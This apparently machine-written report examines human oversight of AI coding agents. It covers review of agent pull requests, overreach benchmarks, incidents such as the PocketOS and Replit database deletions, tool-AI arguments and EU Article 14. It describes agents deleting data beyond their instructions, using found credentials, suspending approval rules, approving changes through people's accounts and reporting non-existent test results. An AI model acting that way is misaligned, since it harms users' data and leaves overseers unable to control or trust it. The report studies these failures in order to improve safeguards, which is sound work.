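Even this later check is often missing from the public record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4%. Agents alone had reviewed about 23%, and a person had visibly taken part in only 15.9%.

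These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, and a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person also visibly took part in reviewing both kinds at similar rates, 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix an error, rather than assessments of the code.

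A second study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), tracked only merged changes, across the full histories of 2,860 public projects that used agents. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

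This is real progress, but it matters a lot what counts as a review. The next table shows who took part, averaged across projects over the whole period. The shares with no review are higher than the February figure because they include the early months and weight all projects equally, regardless of size.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
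| Only the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent-written change is usually the developer who started the agent. That developer counts as an independent reviewer if we treat the agent as the real author. If we treat the agent as a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and about three-quarters of agent-written changes had no independent human reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Either way, the developer is a person who could have refused the change, but someone who has just asked for the work and wants it finished is not the most sceptical reviewer.

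Review can also become more common without becoming more careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. More projects could be requiring review while each reviewer puts less effort into it.

Some evidence suggests that approval can act as a real barrier. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 1,000 agent-written pull requests with a similar number by people in five projects. Nearly all the agents' changes came from Devin, a coding agent that submits work under its own account. Among changes that no third party had approved, the projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's. Human authors could often merge their own work, and did so in 88% of those cases. In these five projects, which can't represent all of GitHub, agents needed someone else's approval much more than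 people did.

### When an agent gives the approval

That barrier depends on being able to tell agents from people. At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes loan-analysis software, agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the startup's technical lead, examines 263 changes the company merged into its main product between 3 and 16 October. Every change had an approval from an account other than its author's, as the company's rules required.

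For 71 of the changes (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, though GitHub listed one person as the author and another as the approver.

Some of the 71 approvals were Manji's own decisions, which the agent passed on, and others were left to the agent, but Manji kept no record of which were which. The other 192 changes may also have involved agents, since one of the two engineers used them to read the code and draft reviews, then checked their findings and decided what to post. The team is very small and the study's author managed it, but other teams that share accounts with agents would have the same gap in their records. Before October, agents had also suspended the approval rule around some merges.

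Under auto mode's current instructions, the reviewer must block Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests. These rules are good but hard to enforce, because the approval record looks the same whether a person or an agent clicked "approve".

Some teams now let a model approve changes openly. Since September, administrators have been able to count GitHub Copilot's approval towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The record shows that the approval came from Copilot, which is at least more honest than using a person's account. But a project that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's no longer requires a person to review the change.

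### Automated code review

Models can be useful reviewers even when they have no power to approve. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that reviews every pull request inside OpenAI. It can search the whole project and run code, which helped it find more of the serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the diff.

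OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer hold back some of its doubts, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It aims to make a comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

**value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose that catching a certain bug saves 60 minutes, checking the reviewing model's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the model estimates a 70% chance that the bug is real, commenting saves an average of 42 − 10 − 1.5, or 30.5 minutes. At 15%, the result is 9 − 10 − 4.25, or about −5 minutes, so the model should not comment. A 15% chance would easily justify a comment if the bug could erase customers' data, but only a model that factored in that damage would make one.

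The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These rates suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

A separate test used bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found fewer of them in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, and a model may tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. The models tested are about a year old, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

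An automated code reviewer, like a human one, also can't see harm that doesn't appear in the code under review. It can examine the two corrected lines in the earlier example more thoroughly than a tired colleague would, but those lines don't show the deleted database or the leaked names. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because a team may take a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

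Teams still have a strong reason to rely on these tools, because agents produce so much code. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. At Anthropic, an assistant called Claude Tag submits 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Anthropic says its merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and Manji cites a company figure of over 30,000 a day. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day.

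## How often do unchecked agents overstep, and what damage has followed?

A human check is worthwhile only if agents attempt things that someone should stop. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach show that they do. Those cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because they came from sessions where somebody had already noticed a problem. Several research groups have tried to measure the rate by giving agents prepared tasks and recording every action.

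### One run in five

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. They define overreach strictly. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to look through a work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Although nothing important is lost, they count this as a failure because the user asked only for suggestions.

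Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases of overreach from forums, news reports, research papers and legal documents. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and specific actions that would go beyond the instruction. They then changed the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the forbidden action is to post there from the user's account. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any of the listed actions. Other overreach isn't counted, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher.

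Every task contains something that makes the agent more likely to overstep. The instruction may be vague, an urgent item may appear alongside the ones the user mentioned, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The task doesn't state the limit, and the sandbox doesn't block the forbidden action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't monitor its actions.

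The study tested four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 10.5% of runs in the lowest-scoring setup, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 26.6% in the highest, which used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents also weren't much more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm, such as lost money or data. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

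In another set of matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A defence designed only to stop prompt injection would miss most of the oversteps under ordinary pressures.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every setup. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of task and setup. If each run had carried an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so a long run of good behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence about behaviour on another.

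Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since easier tasks may have prompted more questions. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs where the agent asked the user anything, it asked its first question only after the first forbidden action. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse every out-of-scope proposal, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

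### A test where agents rarely crossed the line

A smaller test in late October 2026 gave a much more reassuring result. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran four coding agents in headless mode with their permission prompts off. The main question was whether a page of written rules in a project controls what an agent does. Three of the agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, also worked on tasks with a boundary built in:

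- A service refused the agent's request, and the documentation listed an old route marked "do not use" that would have done the job.
- The agent's own access token had expired or didn't fit the job, and a more powerful one was lying in a file.
- Material the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

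In 90 of the runs, a simple program with no model in it blocked and logged forbidden requests to the service. Agents made such requests in 5 of these 90 runs, all using OpenCode, and the program stopped them all. Without this program, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs where the project contained a neutral page of text, and in none of 30 other runs. Claude Code did not cross a boundary or try to in any of its 60 runs.

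These numbers are small, and if we treat the runs as independent, 5 in 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 12%. Dhuri also found an error in the test script, which kept the gate on in runs that should have been repeated without it. As a result, for most of the boundaries, nobody knows how often agents with the written rules, or with no page at all, would have got through.

### How task design changes the answer

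Part of the gap probably comes from how clear the limits were in each task. Dhuri's agents often encountered a refusal or a written warning, while Zhang and colleagues' agents had to infer the limit from the request.

For *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 76 coding tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the request said what the user consented to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, overreach rose from 3.9% with the consent text to 15.8% without it. With GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, in the same harness, it rose from 0% to 17.1%. But in a larger set of tasks that also varied the wording, the clutter and the traps, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

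| Test | How the agent could learn the limit | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all setups | From the request and its context | 19.2% of 6,864 |
| Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Stated in the request | 3.9% of 76 |
| Qu and colleagues, same tasks and setup | From the request and its context | 15.8% of 76 |
| Dhuri, behind the gate | Often from a refusal or warning | 5.6% of 90 (attempts) |
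| Dhuri, no gate, neutral text | Often from a refusal or warning | 6.7% of 60 |

The measured rate also depends on what counts as overstepping. In 9 runs of the tasks with the expired or wrong token, OpenCode used the more powerful token it had found. Dhuri recorded this separately and didn't count it as crossing the boundary, because the agent hadn't destroyed anything, though many users would call it overreach. On a looser measure, which counts any forbidden request that reached the ungated service, the rate was 7 in 45, or 16%. That is close to the 19.2%, although the service refused three of the seven requests.

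Researchers also choose tasks that will produce some overreach, since a test in which every agent behaves well can't be used to compare them. Qu and colleagues accepted a task only if a scripted careless agent would set off more of its traps than a careful one. *SNARE* (2026), which builds coding tasks to draw out overreach, reports a rate of 19.51%. A different choice of tasks could have greatly changed either this figure or the 19.2%, so their closeness shouldn't be treated as confirmation.

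Two studies differ on how much the harness affects overstepping. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. They attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. Zhang and colleagues found similar rates in OpenHands (18.1%) and Anthropic's agent kit (19.6%). Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear how much the asking helped.

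Most everyday requests don't come with a trap, so the rate in ordinary use is probably well below one in five, but none of these tests measure how far below. The tests also last only minutes, and an agent left working all night has many more chances to go wrong.

### What 290 public reports can tell us

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels.

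Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated damage. Some of the 83 are complaints about too many permission prompts, such as one from a Claude Code user whose bypass mode wasn't working.

Zhong and colleagues linked 80 reports to auto-approve, where the user had let the agent act without asking. They linked 31 to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, such as a prompt for `python3 setup.py` and one for a long one-line script that a person would have to work through piece by piece. The two groups overlap slightly and together cover 105 reports. The researchers linked 147 reports to failures of other guardrails, including some that agents got around.

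The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June. The two percentages describe different populations, since the reports cover 13 products over two years and include flaws that never hurt anyone. Their similarity is therefore not evidence that turning off prompts makes no difference.

Nor do the reports give a rate of harm, which would need two numbers:

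**harm per session = sessions with harm ÷ all sessions**

The 158 incidents are an unknown fraction of all harmful sessions, and the study has no figure for total sessions. If one harmful session in a hundred led to a public report, there would have been 15,800 harmful sessions. That would be about one in 630 if people had run 10 million sessions in total, or one in 63,000 if they had run a billion. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users more likely to report problems on GitHub.

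The reports are better evidence about what goes wrong. Among the 207 that describe an incident or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project folder. Where the report recorded how the agent responded, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a loss. In another 11%, the agent's messages were false, for example describing test results that didn't exist.

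Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took considerable work to reverse. People are probably more likely to post about a file they lost for good than one they recovered quickly, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents may be lower.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. This looks more promising than asking people to judge commands in advance, because the user sees which files have changed. But it can't take back a leaked password, and it doesn't cover databases on another company's servers.

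### Replit, July 2025

Some of the best-known losses have been in such databases. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which runs an online service for building software, destroyed more than 1,200 records in a live database during a deployment task. Qu and colleagues briefly cite the case as evidence that overreach does real harm, but they don't say whether a human check failed or was never there, or whether anyone recovered the records.

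### An OpenClaw agent and a real inbox, February 2026

In the case Yan recounts, the safety researcher whose agent deleted emails was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes Yue's posts about it. On 23 February, Yue connected OpenClaw to a real email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

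That sentence was the only check described, and it didn't work. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer. SmarterArticles doesn't report how many emails were lost or whether Yue got them back.

This probably happened because the real inbox was much larger. The harness had to shorten the conversation to fit it in, and the instruction to wait seems to have dropped out. Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in 28 of their reports. When Yue later asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This isn't good evidence against the explanation, because Yue's question had just put the instruction back into the model's input.

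### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent could send requests to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane wrote that a single request from the agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. He posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day as lifeof_jer. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* gives the same details.

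According to Qu and colleagues' summary of Crane's report, no confirmation prompt appeared before the deletion, so the human check couldn't have worked, however careful Crane was. Crane also couldn't realistically have interrupted the agent within nine seconds. The loss of the backups was arguably the worse failure, because it removed the most obvious way to recover.

This is only Crane's side of the story, and Crane blames two vendors as well as the agent. Much of the coverage focused on the "confession", in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list shows that the model can produce the rules when asked, but it doesn't explain why the request went through.

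A person's earlier decisions can contribute to this kind of loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev lost 2.5 years of a website's records after deciding, against Claude's advice, to put a second site on the same infrastructure. Tom's Hardware attributes the accident to poor supervision and says the story ended fairly happily.

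### The 48,218 files, September 2026

The details of the next case are only alleged, in a developer's Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on the post on 25 September.

A developer was using Claude Code on a Windows computer to repair software that analysed stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which relays a second TechRadar report, the developer told the agent to copy the files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 folders that were links to the developer's working files. During the cleanup, the agent followed the links and deleted the files there. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, but was only supposed to delete about 7,300.

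Recovery was difficult because the deletion also damaged Git, the tool that stores a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The agent did report the accident immediately, in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read.

None of these reports includes the permission mode. A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributes it to a cleanup script that the agent had written. A prompt would probably have asked the developer to approve a script that cleaned up a test folder, which was what the developer wanted. To see the danger, the developer would have needed to know that the folder contained links and that the script would follow them. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the test folder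 would have been a better safeguard, provided the real files were outside that folder.

### A person who approved every deletion

One of the 290 reports describes a loss that happened despite approval prompts. A Reddit user was programming with Claude, which repeatedly tried to delete configuration files with `rm -rf`, a command that removes whole folders without asking for confirmation. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, the user approved the command each time without reading the prompt. It is unclear from the summary whether the files were recoverable.

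This loss was much smaller than PocketOS's, but it is the clearest documented failure of the human check itself. The harness showed each of these deletions to a person before running it, and the person refused none of them. The commands were well known, since `rm -rf` is one of the first that programmers learn to be careful with.

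## Can AI be kept as a text-only tool when letting it act pays?

A command in a chat window does nothing until the user copies and runs it. Some writers on AI safety have argued for more than a decade that advanced AI should always work this way, as a "tool AI" that gives advice and leaves people to decide what to carry out. Critics reply that systems that act are more useful and will replace those that only advise.

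### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked those goals. He also thought the charity had overlooked a safer design.

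The post's main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky breaks such a program into two steps. The first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. In a tool, the second step explains the result to the user, while in an agent it carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write "communication" instructions instead of "execution" ones. Karnofsky believed almost all modern software allowed this.

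In a coding harness, for example, a developer could replace the line that runs each tool call with one that prints it, and the model's first call would be the same.

The strongest version of the argument is that this small change keeps people in control no matter how capable the system becomes. A bad plan does no harm unless somebody carries it out. Users can compare the options, ask for the reasoning and try a plan on a small scale first. A program that only scores and displays options has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

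Karnofsky also considered whether a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide, and that programmers could later drop particular review steps once the process had proved reliable. Users of coding assistants have similarly dropped review steps, but on weaker grounds. Hundreds of harmless commands in a row show that most commands are harmless, but they are little evidence about the next one.

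### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the calculating step has no aims of its own, which is safe to assume for Google Maps but doubtful for language models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human writing, and that further training on rewards can add goals nobody intended. A model with such a goal could pursue it through its advice alone.

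They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version. The training data would distinguish "this person wrote X" from "X is true", so that the model, called the Predictor, learns to estimate whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. A model rewarded that way might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them.

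The paper's main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

**probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

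Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together, which random error would rarely produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training points towards harm. Neither quantity has been measured, and the method for labelling the training data exists only as a list of requirements. The result covers only harm from the Predictor's own hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or the safety of agents that people build on top of it.

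When the system needs to act, separate code that people can inspect would propose an action and query the Predictor for the probability that the action causes harm. The code would then compare that probability with the risk of doing nothing, using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If acting carries a 2% risk and doing nothing carries 0.5%, the difference in log-odds is about 1.4. A threshold of 1 would block the action, and a threshold of 2 would allow it.

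In this design, the advice no longer has to go to a person. People choose the threshold, and a model judges each action. This model is much like the reviewer model in a coding assistant, but its training is intended to leave it without goals. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

Bengio and colleagues also conceded in 2025 that someone could turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step. A harness does this with a language model.

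### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI is unstable because agents are more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half of a job's time, making everything else instant can only double the speed. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and waits another 20 for approvals. A model ten times as fast would cut the total from 40 minutes to 22, and removing the approvals as well would cut it to 2. As the model gets faster, waiting for approvals takes up a larger share of the total time.

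People may also come to contribute little to a tool's decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players used chess programs to help choose their moves. At first the humans picked most of the moves, but by about 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Gwern also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, which fits the low refusal rates in the experiment with paid testers.

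The other half of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to look up, run experiments and learn from the results. Gwern offers a proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can do everything the tool does and decline to act when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. In the tests of overreach described earlier, an agent asked only to suggest which emails to delete also deleted some.

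Code interpreters support Gwern's claim about intelligence, since running code lets a model fix its own mistakes. But a sandboxed interpreter also allows this, so a model can get much of the gain in intelligence without being able to change anything that matters to the user.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources may count itself among those resources and recommend that the owner let it act.

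Karnofsky had anticipated one form of the economic objection, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them. That reply is less convincing now that agents are ordinary commercial products, sold by companies that publish safety tests. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies make their models act because it makes business sense and users want it. Bengio and colleagues largely agree that competition favours more autonomous AI, and see global coordination as the only solution.

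Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places. He predicts only that people will prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

### What the 25% figure can show

Commercial evidence for Gwern's view comes mostly from companies that sell agents. In its August post about the new default, Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. It didn't describe the comparison group or say whether it adjusted for differences between the users.

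Selection alone could produce that number. Suppose keen users of Claude Code submit 10 pull requests a week and casual users submit 6, whichever mode they choose. If 75% of auto mode users are keen and 30% of the others are, auto mode users average 9 pull requests a week and the others average 7.2. Auto mode users then submit 25% more, even though the mode has no effect.

The gap between auto mode and manual approval could also be larger than the published 25%, because some of the people outside auto mode were presumably in bypass mode, which has even fewer interruptions. A count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful they are. An agent can split one job into three pull requests, and somebody still has to read them.

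Anthropic's schedule made a better test possible. New Team sessions started in auto mode from 14 August, while Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. Comparing the change in output between the two groups while their defaults differed would cancel out any steady difference between them.

The evidence about interruptions is more direct. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all Claude Code use, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This is believable because auto mode removes most of the prompts that used to interrupt Claude. But it doesn't mean that output rose ninefold, because an agent can spend a long time on the wrong approach when an interruption might have corrected it.

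Trębacz and colleagues likewise describe "large productivity costs" from approval prompts at OpenAI, without giving a figure. They report that most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, now runs with the reviewer model on. An AI company's staff aren't typical customers, but their choices suggest that the people who know the product best don't want to approve each step.

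### What engineers did about the prompts

Vorwerck interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. Anthropic chose the companies and published their accounts to promote the feature, so the accounts can't show how common such experiences are. They do show what these people wanted to get rid of and what they kept.

Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping the checks too dangerous. Engineer Kai Zhou began building a substitute that sent each action to a small model. The system approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent any sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out. Nuro's engineers now leave research agents running overnight. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, it would have stopped at the first prompt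 that appeared after everyone had gone to bed.

Zhou credits auto mode alone with making this possible. But bypass mode would also have kept the agent running, and a well-configured sandbox might have too. The run is good evidence that work without prompts has value, but weaker evidence that such work needs a reviewer model.

Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were drifting towards bypassing permission checks altogether. The reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

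These accounts fit the wider pattern. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started in bypass mode, and many of Kiro's users turned on its equivalent. People went out of their way to remove the prompts before Anthropic made auto mode the default. This supports Gwern's argument much better than the 25% does, because people who find a check annoying enough will remove it whether or not it slows them down.

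Yet the engineers kept some manual checks. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call manually. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. All three wanted to check actions that would be hard to undo or would reach other people.

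Text-only tools are also still used elsewhere. In Pan and colleagues' study, for example, one agent only recommended fixes, and engineers carried them out. Gwern's economic argument is weakest where mistakes are serious and waiting for a person does little harm.

### Sandboxes, undo and a few prompts

Defenders of human control can accept most of this and still reject constant approval as the way to maintain that control. They can limit what an agent can do, make its actions reversible where possible, and require human approval only for the few actions that are neither blocked nor reversible.

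An invented example shows why this could work better. An agent attempts 100 dangerous actions under two arrangements. The refusal rates, about 5% after many prompts and 17% early in a session, are those of Anthropic's testers. The other numbers are made up.

| | A prompt for every action | Limits and a few prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Blocked by a limit or easily undone | 0 | 60 |
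| Shown to the user | 100 | 30 |
| Refused by the user | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful actions that go through | 95 | 35 |

The user refuses the same number of actions in both columns, so the whole improvement comes from the limits. Even if the user approved everything, only 40 harmful actions would go through in the second column, compared with 100 in the first.

The result depends heavily on the invented 60. People also give up limits for the same reasons they give up prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can let those commands run outside the sandbox.

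In a near miss at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control over the company's cloud account. A reviewer model noticed the mismatch and blocked the attempt. If Claude's own account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the reviewer had missed it.

Gusto combines the two approaches. It routes calls to connected services through a proxy that restricts what agents can do, so the restrictions apply before auto mode makes any decision. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders.

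### What Article 14 requires

A legal duty could keep people involved even where market pressure would remove them. The best-known such duty is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the organisation that uses the system, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

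- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or something similar

None of these requires a person to approve each action before it takes effect. A stop button can satisfy the last one, but it wouldn't have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Article 14 requires prior approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

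The duty on automation bias is also rather weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful in Wu and colleagues' survey, so awareness may not be enough either. A rule limiting how many prompts a person faces in an hour might do more than a warning about bias.

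### When it applies, and to whom

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready to assess systems.

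An ordinary coding assistant probably won't fall under Article 14 even then. One of the two ways a system can become high-risk, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains, is for its intended purpose to match a use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. Helping people write software in general is not a listed use.

The second way is through regulated products, where a system may count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The July amendment narrowed that term by defining a safety function as one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amendment's introduction excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, a description that fits most coding assistants fairly well.

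The answer can change if a company sets up the same agent to rank job applicants, because that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, also address agents that work together. The law firm Arthur Cox reads them as applying the rules to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the job among several agents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

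Intended purpose is an awkward test for general-purpose agents, because a coding agent with access to a hospital's live database can do serious harm even if its official purpose is "help with programming". Article 14 was written for systems that make or inform decisions about people, but the losses in the previous section mostly came from ordinary office and programming work.

### Liability in the SAFE AI Act draft

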